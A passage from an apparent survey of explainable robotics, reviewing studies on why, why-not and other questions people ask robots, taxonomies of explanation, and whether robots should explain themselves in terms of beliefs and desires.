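Surprisingly, Why Not explanations did worse than Why explanations, even though the two were logically equivalent. If a robot can only keep or bin a milk carton, the path that led it to bin the carton also shows why it did not keep it. Why Not explanations probably did worse because they leave more work to the reader. They connect the conditions to something the system did not do, rather than to what it did, so anyone trying to learn the rule has to turn a negative statement into a positive one.

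Lim, Dey and Avrahami rightly limit the result to this task, because their participants had to learn from examples how a small system made its decisions, and a Why explanation comes close to stating the rule behind those decisions. A How To explanation might be more useful to someone who wants to change what a system does, and a What If explanation to someone deciding whether to leave it unattended at home.

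Studies of other tasks have found different results. According to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, Omeiza and colleagues compared several types of explanation for self-driving cars and found that Why Not explanations improved people's understanding the most. Winikoff cites work by Omeiza and colleagues, possibly a separate experiment, in which people understood the car about equally well whether they received contrastive or plain Why explanations. However, those given contrastive explanations were better at judging who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

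Contrastive answers have the advantage of being short. One of Winikoff's examples is a BDI agent that fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the staff kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
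- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

Winikoff's program answers the question "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" by removing from the full answer everything that doesn't bear on the choice between the two cards. Only two parts remain: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff ran the program on 1,000 randomly generated agents. Once the full answers had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive answer no longer grew with them.

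Winikoff then showed people six situations involving a pancake-making robot or a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Some participants received full answers, some received contrastive answers and some received none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Yet when people saw both answers side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in another two, and had no clear preference in the rest.

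One of the contrastive answers that people disliked explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. Winikoff suggests that participants hadn't been thinking about tossing. The program had removed the fact that the pancake was ready, which was the important part for anyone who wanted to know why the robot flipped it at that moment.

Neither kind of answer produced significantly more trust than no answer. In two of the six situations, people who received no answer were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received the full answer. Winikoff suspects that the full answers were too long or complicated.

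These results are compatible with those of Lim, Dey and Avrahami. Winikoff measured people's trust and how well they thought they understood, while the earlier studies tested what participants had learned. The contrastive answers also left out a lot of irrelevant material, and there is little to leave out when a system has only a few rules. Why Not answers seem most useful when an agent has many reasons for an action and the explainee has a particular alternative in mind.

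### What people ask a household robot

In all these experiments, the researcher chose the question. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (October 2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues instead collected questions from 100 people recruited online. Participants watched short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding laundry or cooking shrimp, and read reports of what a robot had done while its user was out. They wrote down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

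Wachowiak and colleagues removed unclear questions and disguised commands such as "Could you clean the fridge?", then sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The examples in this table are about the milk and do not come from the dataset.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Which cartons did you throw out? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you defrost the freezer too? |
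| Assessment of the task or its own performance | 10.7% | Did you check every shelf? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bin the milk? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | Is there any milk left? |
| Time | 6.5% | When did you throw it out? |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | How did you know it had expired? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy tidying the kitchen? |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What would you do if a carton leaked? |
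| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you decide where to start? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you wipe the shelves next? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How does your camera work? |

Fewer than one question in ten was a why-question, and only 28% of those stated a foil, as when one participant asked, "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Much of the theory of explanation rests on questions of this kind, but they made up less than 3% of the dataset. Miller would expect many of the other why-questions to have an unstated foil. A robot that has packed an orange in a lunchbox could guess that "why the orange?" means "why the orange rather than the other fruit on the table?"

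People gave the highest ratings to questions about potential problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something or how it makes sure that it does a task correctly. These averaged 4.01, after adjusting for differences between participants and between scenarios. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53. The 0.43 gap between potential problems and why-questions is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale, and every category scored above 3.5. People rated only the questions they had thought of themselves, so the scores don't show how they would have rated other questions.

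Wachowiak and colleagues compared questions from the 76 participants who reported little experience with robots and the 24 who reported more. Beginners asked more about simple facts. Details of what the robot did accounted for 23.3% of their questions and 15.7% of the experienced participants' questions, while the state of the surroundings accounted for 9.8% and 3.1%. Experienced participants asked more about potential problems and about how the robot made decisions. The exact differences are uncertain because the experienced group had only 24 people.

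People's questions also depended on how they learned about the robot's work. Questions about the details of what it did made up 36% of those asked after written reports but only 16% of those asked after videos, presumably because the videos had already shown many of these details. An owner who comes home to find the milk gone is in a position closer to that of the people who read reports.

The study has several limits. The videos averaged 35 seconds and mostly showed robots succeeding, although a few of the written reports included failures such as a broken plate. Participants saw each robot do a given task only once, and they might ask different questions after living with it for a year. They also had to write a set number of questions, including some that went beyond what they had seen, so the share of each question type may not match what people would ask unprompted. However, the instructions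 requested questions that would require the robot to explain itself, which should if anything have encouraged people to ask "why" questions.

The categories also depend on judgement. One researcher devised them and labelled all the questions. A second person labelled a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them. The share of why-questions depends on where some of the boundaries are drawn. "How did you know the milk had expired?" and "How did you decide to throw it out?" belong to two other categories, but both are about the grounds for an action. Adding those two categories to the why-questions raises the share from 9.8% to 21.6%.

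### Questions in cars, games and emergencies

Why-questions were about as rare in an earlier study of a computer game. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) asked ten pairs of students to watch a recorded match of the strategy game StarCraft II and work out how one of the players made decisions. They told the students that this player was an AI agent, though it was a human professional.

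The students asked each other 202 questions. Penney and colleagues sorted them using a slightly modified version of Lim and Dey's types and classified 148 (73%) as What questions. Only 21 (10%) were about why the player had or had not done something. What questions also made up 73% of those from eight of the ten pairs, so the result does not depend on the other two pairs, who asked 140 of the questions.

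Many of these What questions went beyond a running commentary. Some were about which units a player was building, and others were about when something had started or what was going on in a whole area of the map. Professional commentators seem to address the same interests. In two matches that Penney and colleagues analysed, What questions made up 48% and 54% of the questions that the commentary implicitly answered. *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) examined such commentators as a possible model for systems that explain agents to ordinary users.

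About half of the why-questions followed something unexpected, such as a large army standing idle in a corner. Two pairs saw only standard play and asked no why-questions. This could also help explain the low share of why-questions in the household study, where most of the robots did what people would expect.

*What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) examines the questions people ask a self-driving car. Seventeen participants each watched six driving videos, four of which showed a crash or near-crash, and were told that the car was driving itself. They could type questions to the car, and a researcher secretly wrote the replies. They asked over 300 questions, very few of them about the uneventful drives. Why, What and How questions were common, while explicit Why Not and What If questions were much rarer.

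Molaei and colleagues sorted the questions by purpose instead of by first word. In 18.5% of them, people were contesting what the car had done. For example, one person asked what had taken the car so long to stop before it almost hit the vehicle ahead. Although this question begins with "what", it is a demand to know why the car didn't brake sooner. The largest group, at 23.9%, was questions that could help repair trust, such as whether anyone was hurt and whether the car could have avoided the crash.

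A second experiment, with 83 people, tested whether answering such questions improves understanding. Some participants only watched the videos. Others also read an account of the incident, questioned a language model that had information about it, or did both. Those who did both understood the car's decisions better than those who only watched the videos or could ask questions but had no account to read. In the first study, people had often struggled to ask comprehensive questions, so a system that only answers questions may leave out things people need to know.

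People working in teams under time pressure almost never ask explicit why-questions. *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) studied teams of two to four people in a simulated emergency, who had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a safe area. Each person had a sensor that always gave an object's weight correctly but could be wrong about whether it was dangerous. Some objects were too heavy for one person, so the players had to coordinate by typing messages.

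The players sent 2,607 messages in 20 sessions, and four researchers labelled 1,000 of them. The label "why" was for messages that asked for or offered a justification for an action, a decision or an observation. No message received this label from three or more of the four researchers. The most common messages were sensor reports, which players could send by pressing a button, followed by confirmations such as "Ok 9" and messages about what someone was doing.

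But the players did exchange reasons. If a player reports that an object is probably dangerous and that her sensor is 72.5% reliable, her teammates can see why she wants to carry it away. Roig Vilamala and colleagues observed that people discussed why they thought an object was dangerous without explicitly asking why. The "why" label never won a majority, perhaps partly because the same message could also count as a description of an object. At least three researchers agreed on a label for only 61% of the messages.

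Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects (a correlation of −0.28), but a larger share of what they collected was dangerous (0.30). Typing takes time, and sharing sensor readings presumably saved people some useless trips. But with only 20 sessions, correlations this size could easily be due to chance. The players were also all human, and people might talk differently to a robot.

### Has the field concentrated too much on "why"?

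Wachowiak and colleagues observe that most work in explainable robotics focuses on why-questions. Earlier studies gave some grounds for this. Those that used Lim and Dey's types had found Why questions to be much in demand, so Penney and colleagues were surprised when their own results differed. In the newer counts, which come from different settings and methods, people who watch an agent mostly want to know other things.

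Answers to why-questions may be just as useful as other answers, even if people ask for them less often. A person may need a why-explanation only once a month, when the robot has thrown away her food or bumped into her bed, but that explanation may matter more than all the times it told her how long the laundry took. Why explanations helped people most in the tests by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, and Why Not explanations did so in one comparison by Omeiza and colleagues. No study here measured, for the same robot, both how often people ask a question and how much they learn from the answer.

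People rated questions about potential problems as the most important for household robots, while What If explanations did little to improve understanding in the tests by Lim, Dey and Avrahami. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of hypothetical question. A What If answer from a decision tree shows what the system would do with other values of the same inputs. The robot's tree can handle a later date on the carton but not a leak, because it has no input for leaks. To answer the question about the leaking carton, the robot needs a way to predict its own behavior in a situation that its designers may never have tested.

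The stronger criticism of the field is that it has prepared robots to answer too few kinds of questions. A robot that records only its reasons for acting can't tell its owner whether any milk is left. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, a robot needs a list of what it can do, or a model that predicts this, to answer questions about its abilities, and a record of how well it usually does to answer questions about its performance. A language model that lacks this information may make up a fluent answer.

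### Does a factual answer explain anything?

If the owner asks what the robot threw out and it replies "one carton of milk", this is not an explanation in Miller's sense, because it doesn't answer a why-question. By that standard, most of the questions in the household dataset don't ask for explanations, although the participants were told to write questions that would make the robot explain itself. Either ordinary people use the word "explanation" more broadly than Miller does, or the participants wanted the facts first so that they could work out the reasons themselves.

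The grammatical form of a question does not reliably show what type of explanation it asks for. "What was the point of that?" asks for a purpose, and Penney and colleagues sensibly classified it as a why-question. The household dataset classes questions about which goal the robot was pursuing as questions about the details of what it did, yet the answer "I was trying to clean out the fridge" would partly explain why the milk is gone.

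The same fact can be an explanation in one conversation and not in another. "The date I read was four days ago" is an explanation if the owner has asked why the milk is in the bin, but just a report if she is checking how well the camera works. The sensor readings in the emergency task served as explanations because everyone already knew that the team was looking for dangerous objects.

It seems best to count an answer as an explanation if it gives the explainee a cause or reason for something she wants explained, whatever word her question begins with. If she only wants to know whether to go shopping, a household robot's answer "There is no milk left" is not an explanation. It is still part of the robot's intelligibility, which includes what the robot knows as well as why it acts, and a robot that couldn't give such answers would be of little use to her.

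## Types of explanation by what they cite: reasons, functions, mechanisms and laws

A clear question about a robot's behaviour still leaves open what kind of fact the answer should cite, such as the robot's goal of keeping the fridge clean, a date it misread or a rule in its program. Philosophers of science have long classified explanations by what they cite, mostly explanations of natural phenomena. Psychologists have done the same for the explanations people give of each other's behaviour. Robots fit somewhat awkwardly into both traditions because they are machines that pursue goals.

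### Six kinds from the philosophy of science

Rausa, Augello and Lieto (2025), in *Towards an Ontology of Human Explanations of Robotic Behavior*, apply the philosophers' categories to robots. An *ontology* here is a formal list of concepts and relations that a computer can reason over. They built theirs for HERB (Human Explanation of Robotic Behavior), a project that interviews people about what robots do, and they hope robots could also use it to produce explanations. This table applies the ontology's six main kinds of explanation to the milk example.

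| Kind | What it cites | Explanation of the milk |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | A general law from which the event follows | The robot bins every carton with a past date in its memory, and it had stored a past date for this one. |
| Mechanistic | The parts of a system and how they interact | The camera photographed the carton, the vision system turned the image into a date, the program compared it with today's date, and the arm dropped the carton in the bin. |
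| Causal | What brought the event about | The misread date triggered the decision to bin the milk. |
| Functional | A role in a larger system | Binning old food keeps the fridge fit for use. |
| Evolutionary | Change and adaptation over time | The engineers tried several versions of the robot and kept the one that left the least old food behind. |
| Teleological | A goal | The robot binned the milk to get the fridge clean. |

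"Deductive-nomological" means "by deduction from laws". Hempel and Oppenheim, who introduced the idea in 1948, held that an explanation is a valid argument with the event as its conclusion. The robot's decision tree from the previous section supplies one, where c is its confidence in the date and d is the number of days since that date:

1. Whenever c ≥ 0.90 and d > 0, the robot bins the carton.
2. For this carton, c = 0.97 and d = 4.
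3. Therefore, the robot binned this carton.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is hardly a law, because it describes one robot's program, which the next software update could change, and it holds only while the arm works. Hempel and Oppenheim also required the premises to be true. The second premise is true only because it is about the numbers in the robot's memory; the real date had not passed. If the robot had a learned policy that bins such cartons with a probability of 0.1, there would be no valid argument. Rausa and colleagues accept that the requirement is very strict and many good scientific explanations fail it.

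They describe functional explanation in two ways. Following the philosopher Robert Cummins, they first say it explains what a system can do by what its parts can do. For example, the robot can clear out a fridge because it can read dates, compare them and lift cartons. This is close to a mechanistic explanation. Later they say it shows what a behaviour contributes to a larger system, as in the table. This second version can explain why the robot has a routine for binning food, but it does not explain well why the robot threw out fresh milk, since doing so did nothing to keep the fridge fit for use.

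Evolutionary explanations are also about general tendencies. In Rausa and colleagues' example, chameleons most often take on the colours that hide them from birds because birds are their most numerous predators. Such an explanation suits a robot that learned its behaviour over thousands of trials, but is of little use if a programmer wrote the rule.

The ontology treats causal explanations as a type of mechanistic explanation, which seems backwards because an explanation can name a cause without describing any mechanism, as in "The misread date triggered the decision."

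A teleological explanation is *neutral* if it cites only a goal, and *rational* if it also cites beliefs and assumes that the agent acts sensibly on them. "The robot wanted a clean fridge and believed the milk had expired" is rational. It also belongs to a further subtype, *folk psychology*, because it uses everyday words for mental states. Most explanations from BDI agents would belong to this subtype, so a finer division is useful.

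### How people explain behaviour

Malle (2000), in *F.EX*, provides one. This is a manual for researchers who classify people's explanations of behaviour, and it has them ask up to three questions:

1. Does the person giving the explanation see the behaviour as intentional? If not, the explanation cites a plain *cause*.
2. Does it explain only how the action succeeded, or also why the agent intended it? If only the success, it cites an *enabling factor*.
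3. Did the agent have the cited fact in mind when forming the intention? If so, it is a *reason*. If not, it belongs to the *causal history of the reason*.

In "Anne yawned because she hadn't slept enough," the lack of sleep is a plain cause. In "Phoebe finished her work because she drank a lot of coffee," the coffee is an enabling factor, since it doesn't explain why she wanted to finish. Knobe and Malle distinguish reasons from causal history with the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Her reason is that he broke a window. Someone might also explain the punishment by calling her a tyrant, but her character is part of the causal history, since she didn't think, "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him."

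The robot's behaviour can be explained in all four ways:

- "I believed the milk had expired" gives a reason.
- "My vision system misread the date" gives the causal history of that reason.
- "My gripper can hold a full carton" gives an enabling factor.
- "My arm slipped" gives a plain cause, if the robot also knocked over a jar by accident.

For a BDI robot, we can ask whether its program used a stored belief in choosing the action, instead of asking what the robot had in mind. Whether using a belief this way amounts to having a mind is a separate dispute. The program used the belief about the date, so that belief is a reason. The misreading is causal history because the robot's memory held no record of it.

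Malle divides reasons into desires, beliefs and *valuings*. Desires can be fulfilled and beliefs can be true or false, but neither applies to valuings, such as liking skiing. People often leave out the word for the mental state. "It binned the milk because it believed the milk had expired" and "It binned the milk because the milk had expired" both count as belief reasons in the manual. But the second is misleading here because the milk was fresh. A robot should therefore probably keep the words "I believed", at least when it might be wrong.

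### Building an explanation from a goal tree

A BDI agent can find its reasons by looking them up. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues (2010), in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, built virtual characters for training exercises, such as firefighters, whose programs were trees of goals. Each goal or action below the top has a belief attached that the agent must hold before adopting it. The household robot's tree might look like this:

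- Goal: tidy the kitchen
  - Goal: clean the fridge (if it believes that nobody has cleaned it this week)
    - Action: bin the milk (if it believes that the milk has expired)
    - Action: bin the butter (if it believes that the butter has expired)
  - Goal: mop the floor (if it believes that the fridge is clean)

To explain why it binned the milk, the robot can proceed as follows:

1. It finds the action "bin the milk" in the tree.
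2. It goes up to the parent goal, "clean the fridge". Harbers and colleagues call this G+1.
3. It reads the belief attached to the action, that the milk has expired (B+1).
4. It can go up another level to find the goal "tidy the kitchen" (G+2) and the belief that nobody has cleaned the fridge this week (B+2).
5. It can also look ahead to what it will do next, "mop the floor" (Gnext).
6. It chooses which of these to report.

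When Harbers and colleagues asked eight navy instructors to explain the actions of virtual firefighters in their own words, 62 of the 88 explanations contained a single belief or goal and the other 26 contained two. The researchers recommend giving one goal (G+1) and one belief (B+1) by default, as in "I wanted to clean the fridge, and I believed the milk had expired."

They make an exception for an action that is one of several ways to reach its parent goal. For example, an agent that cycles to the shop when it could have driven would otherwise say that it is cycling there because it wants to go to the shop. It should instead cite the goal above that one (G+2), such as buying ingredients.

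The explanation depends on how the programmer arranged the tree. If she inserts the goal "remove expired food" between "clean the fridge" and "bin the milk", the robot behaves exactly as before, but its default explanation now cites a different goal. Harbers and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider the tree's structure as well as the behaviour it produces.

Like the decision tree, the goal tree leaves out the misreading. Kaptein (2020) points out in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that a goal tree does not model how events change the agent's beliefs. To report the misreading, the robot would have to store the source of each belief, for example by linking the date to the photograph.

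Some robots can also explain where their goals come from. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (2022) describes a version of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with built-in "needs" such as social contact and energy. These needs trigger its intentions, so when a user asks why it came over, it can trace the decision back to its need for contact.

### Do people prefer goals or beliefs?

Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared goal-based and belief-based explanations with 19 children and 19 adults. According to Kaptein's later account, the children were aged 8 to 11 and had type 1 diabetes, and the adults were parents at the same diabetes camp. A small humanoid robot described nine actions it had taken to help an imaginary boy called Jimmy. For each action, it offered two explanations, one citing the higher-level goal the action served and the other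 citing the belief that triggered it. Participants chose the one that better helped them understand.

In one case, the robot told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The goal explanation was that the robot wanted to teach him to cope with such episodes, and the belief explanation was that he didn't yet know how to correct his blood sugar.

The median child chose the goal in six of the nine cases and the median adult in seven. Both groups chose goals significantly more often than chance. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042) and may not replicate, because the sample was so small. Kaptein suggests that adults care more about the purpose of what they are being taught.

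Earlier studies had given mixed results. Harbers and colleagues compared the eight navy instructors with 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting. Both groups chose the explanation they found most useful for each action in a list of virtual firefighters' actions, though the scenarios differed. The table adds up their choices of goals (G+1 and G+2) and of beliefs (B+1 and, for the instructors, B+2).

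| How the action serves its parent goal | Instructors: goal | Instructors: belief | Novices: goal | Novices: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several necessary steps, in any order | 83% | 17% | 41% | 50% |
| One of several necessary steps, in a fixed order | 72% | 28% | 57% | 34% |
| One of several alternatives | Not tested | Not tested | 16% | 85% |
| Necessary only under certain conditions | Not tested | Not tested | 4% | 97% |

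The rows for novices don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because some novices chose the next goal.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that experts may prefer explanations that cite goals because experts focus on the bigger picture, while novices need to be told the beliefs because they can't easily guess them. This would fit Kaptein's result, since families who live with diabetes know a lot about it. It would also fit a third study, in which 30 people who could make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. On average, they rated goals higher than beliefs for every type of action tested.

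But the type of action also matters. Novices preferred explanations that cited goals when the steps had a fixed order, and almost always chose ones that cited beliefs when the action depended on a condition. Binning the milk depends on a condition, so someone new to the robot would probably find the belief more useful.

A robot can also cite a belief and a goal together. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, showed 468 people in the UK a household robot's explanations of 28 actions. Each person saw seven explanations that cited a belief, seven that cited a goal, seven that cited both and seven that only restated the action. If the robot had prepared a meal, for example, the belief was that it was close to a usual mealtime. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how useful it was for understanding the action, so the total for each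 type could range from 7 to 49.

The median totals were 42 for explanations that cited both beliefs and goals, 38 for beliefs alone, 36 for goals alone and 20 for restatements. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant until Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's restatement total from their other totals. But this subtraction can't change which type a person rated higher, so it adds little evidence that beliefs are better than goals. The preference for explanations with both is much clearer, although the study measured how useful people found the explanations, not what they learned from them.

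An explanation that cites only a belief and a goal may be incomplete. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, and that single-factor explanations were too short. The household robot could add a valuing, for instance that it would rather waste milk than risk making someone ill, provided its program actually weighs the two that way.

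### Explaining a learned policy

A robot that learned its policy from rewards may have no goal tree. Sado and colleagues class many such agents as *reactive*, because they respond to each situation without a model of the world. Much of what the two schemes describe still applies to them. For example, a camera can still misread a date, and a gripper can still hold a carton. Evolutionary explanations fit such a robot better than one with a goal tree, because training adapted its policy step by step. Explanations that cite reasons are harder to give, because the robot has no stored beliefs or goals to look up.

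Some explanations of these agents cite expected rewards instead. One method that Sado and colleagues mention is *reward decomposition*, which divides the reward into meaningful parts and learns to predict each part separately:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s. Q_c(s, a) is the amount it expects from part c, and the sum runs over all the parts. Suppose the designers reward the robot for hygiene and penalise it for wasting food and for interrupting the owner. For the milk, it might have learned these values:

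| Action | Hygiene | Waste | Interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the milk | 6 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep the milk | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ask the owner | 5 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

The robot bins the milk because that option has the highest total. It can explain this choice with a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Compared with keeping the milk, binning it gains 8 points for hygiene and loses 3 for waste, so the robot only has to mention hygiene. Compared with asking, binning gains 1 point for hygiene and 4 for avoiding an interruption, and loses 2 for waste. Avoiding the interruption is enough to outweigh the waste, so the robot can answer, "I didn't ask because that would have interrupted you."

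These answers resemble valuings because they show what counted for more in the choice, but they don't replace beliefs. For example, the hygiene score of 6 is high because the carton looked old in the camera image, and the table doesn't show this. The robot could add a map of the pixels that influenced the score, which might point the owner to the date. Reward decomposition also requires designers to divide the reward into parts that make sense to people.

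Sado and colleagues also mention memory-based methods, in which the agent records its past attempts and cites how often an action led to success. The robot might say that binning cartons in similar situations had succeeded 92% of the time. This explanation leaves out the cause, as do the statistical explanations that Miller criticises.

### Where careful coders would disagree

The two schemes overlap mainly on reasons, which fall under rational teleological explanation in the HERB ontology. Malle's scheme divides reasons more finely and, unlike the ontology, separates intended from unintended behaviour. The ontology separates laws, mechanisms and evolution, most of which Malle would treat as causes or causal history. The table shows how a coder might classify five explanations.

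| Explanation | HERB ontology | Malle's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "I believed the milk had expired" | Teleological | Reason |
| "My camera misread the date" | Causal | Causal history |
| "My gripper can hold a full carton" | Mechanistic or functional | Enabling factor |
| "My purpose is to keep the fridge safe" | Teleological or functional | Reason or causal history |
| "My battery was low" | Causal | Depends on the case |

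The low battery is hard to classify because the same words can describe different roles. If the robot stopped in the hall because its power ran out, the low battery was a cause. If its program checked the battery and chose to stop, the low battery was a reason. If the low battery made the camera switch to a poorer setting, which led to the misread date, it was part of the causal history of binning the milk. Malle's manual discusses a similar ambiguity in "because she was hungry". Hunger can be Anne's reason for stealing peaches, but it is usually only part of the causal history of her inviting Ben to lunch, since it doesn't explain why she asked him.

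Coders may also disagree about whether the behaviour was intentional. The robot meant to throw out the milk, but not to throw out *good* milk. If the owner asks, "Why did you throw out good milk?", the misread date looks like a plain cause of an unintended result, but if she leaves out "good", the misread date is the causal history of an intentional act. Malle tells coders to follow the explainer's view of the behaviour, but coders often can't tell what that view is from a single sentence.

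Explanations that cite beliefs may be causal as well as teleological. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that psychologists have no good grounds for their common assumption that people think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. For a BDI robot, a programmer can find out whether a belief caused a decision by rerunning the decision with a later expiry date. If the robot then keeps the carton, "I believed the milk had expired" is a causal explanation too, whatever people mean when they explain each other's behaviour this way.

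Automatic coding makes these problems worse. Rausa and colleagues' software classifies an explanation by searching it for words typical of each type, but "purpose" is listed for both functional and teleological explanations, and "consequence" for both deductive-nomological and causal ones. They acknowledge that words alone are not enough. The phrase "the cooling function of the robot's processor" can begin a mechanistic explanation about heat pipes and fans, or a functional one about why cooling matters for reliability.

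An even simpler problem in English is that the search matches strings of letters, and "because" contains "cause". Unless the software first splits the text into words, it will class nearly every answer to a why-question as causal. A robot that generates its own explanations can avoid much of this difficulty by labelling each fact when it retrieves it, according to whether the fact came from the goal tree or the camera's log.

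## Whether a robot should be explained as if it had a mind

When a robot tells its owner "I believed the milk had expired", it uses a word that people normally use about each other. To the programmer, "believed" refers to an entry in the robot's memory. The owner may take it to mean what it would mean coming from a flatmate. Many researchers still recommend such language, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

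1. People explain intentional behaviour by beliefs and desires.
2. They treat much of what robots do as intentional.
3. Explanations work best in the terms that the explainee already uses.
4. So robots should explain themselves by beliefs and desires.

Miller credits de Graaf and Malle with a short version of this argument: people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect the kind of explanation a person would give. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, limit the conclusion to intentional actions. If a robot's arm slips and knocks over a jar, the robot should cite the slip, as a person would. It therefore has to be able to distinguish intentional actions from accidents.

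### Do people treat a robot's behaviour as intentional?

The first premise is the safest. Malle and Knobe found that people call a behaviour intentional only if they think the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, had the necessary skill and was aware of what it was doing. Beliefs and desires are therefore part of what people mean by "intentional". Malle's classification also includes other explanations of intentional actions, such as a person's character, but people usually give reasons.

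*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) tested the second premise with 90 Swedish-speaking university students. 47 saw pictures of a person in a kitchen and 43 saw pictures of a humanoid robot. The captions in both sets described eight things that "Ellis" did or felt, including mopping the floor, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was.

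The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. The students thought the robot had slightly less control over its behaviour (4.08 against 4.61). They saw good behaviour as more intentional in the person (5.40 against 5.00), but they saw burning the cake, breaking the glass and being frustrated as more intentional in the robot. (The paper contradicts itself on this last result, but the overall averages fit the version given here.) Perhaps some students reasoned that somebody must have programmed the robot to do whatever it does.

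The seven causes included goals, personality traits, temporary states and uncontrollable events. The ratings for the person and the robot differed significantly in 12 of the 56 comparisons (58 by the paper's count). Nine of the 12 involved goals or personality. For example, the students found personality a more plausible cause of a fantastic cake when the person had baked it (4.3) than when the robot had (3.3).

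This is good evidence that people can apply human categories to a robot, but weaker evidence that they would choose to. All seven causes came from a model of how people explain human behaviour. The students could not answer that the robot was following its program, or cite a belief. They may also have been going along with a story about a robot with a human name. As Thellman and colleagues point out, people can understand that Donald Duck is angry without believing that he exists.

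Researchers can avoid the first problem by letting people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words. *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) uses the wording of such explanations as evidence. If a woman says that the robot binned the milk because it "thought" the milk was old, she has credited it with a belief. Thellman and Ziemke observe in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* (2019) that someone who says this might still deny that the robot has a mind if asked directly. Thellman and de Graaf cite de Graaf and Malle's study as evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for people. But de Graaf and Malle also proposed a category for explanations that refer to the robot's programming, which people would hardly use for each other.

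### Does it matter how human the robot looks?

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots, which had been rated on a published scale of human likeness from 0 to 100. Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper, scores 10. The small humanoid Nao scores 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scores 97. Participants then read ten household actions and wrote how they would expect the robot to explain each one.

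Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether each implied that the robot had human mental capacities. The table applies their categories to the milk example.

| Category | Implies mental capacities? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking: knowing | Yes | It knew that I don't drink old milk |
| Thinking: learning | Yes | It had learnt from watching me clear out the fridge |
| Desire, with a word for it | Yes | It wanted a clean fridge |
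| Desire, without one | Yes | To keep the fridge clean |
| Perception by a human sense | Yes | It saw the date |
| Perception, sense not specified | Yes | It noticed the date |
| Perception, without a word for it | Yes | The date had passed |
| Feeling | Yes | It was fed up with the smell |
| Choice | Yes | It binned the milk instead of asking me, to save time |
| Instruction from the user | No | I told it to |
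| Program | No | Its program tells it to bin old food |
| Regular event | No | It was the day for cleaning the fridge |
| Technology: another device | No | The fridge sent it an alert |
| Technology: the robot's own | No | It scanned the date |

The share of explanations that implied mental capacities was 64% for HSR, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend was statistically significant but weak (a correlation of 0.18). People expected HSR to mention scanning or sensors more often than the other two robots. The more human a robot looked, the less often they expected it to cite the user's instructions, perhaps because they were reluctant to give such a robot orders. The study was exploratory, and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of the smaller findings may be due to chance.

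The high totals depend on what counts as implying a mental capacity. Kopecka and Such include "The fridge was empty" because the robot must have perceived this. By the same rule, saying that a hall lamp with a light sensor turned on "because it was dark" would imply that the lamp has a mental capacity. "It saw the date" and "It scanned the date" are classified differently, though the owner would learn much the same from either. Two researchers who independently coded half the answers agreed well (κ = 0.74), so the categories are usable, but they don't show that two thirds of the answers were about a mind.

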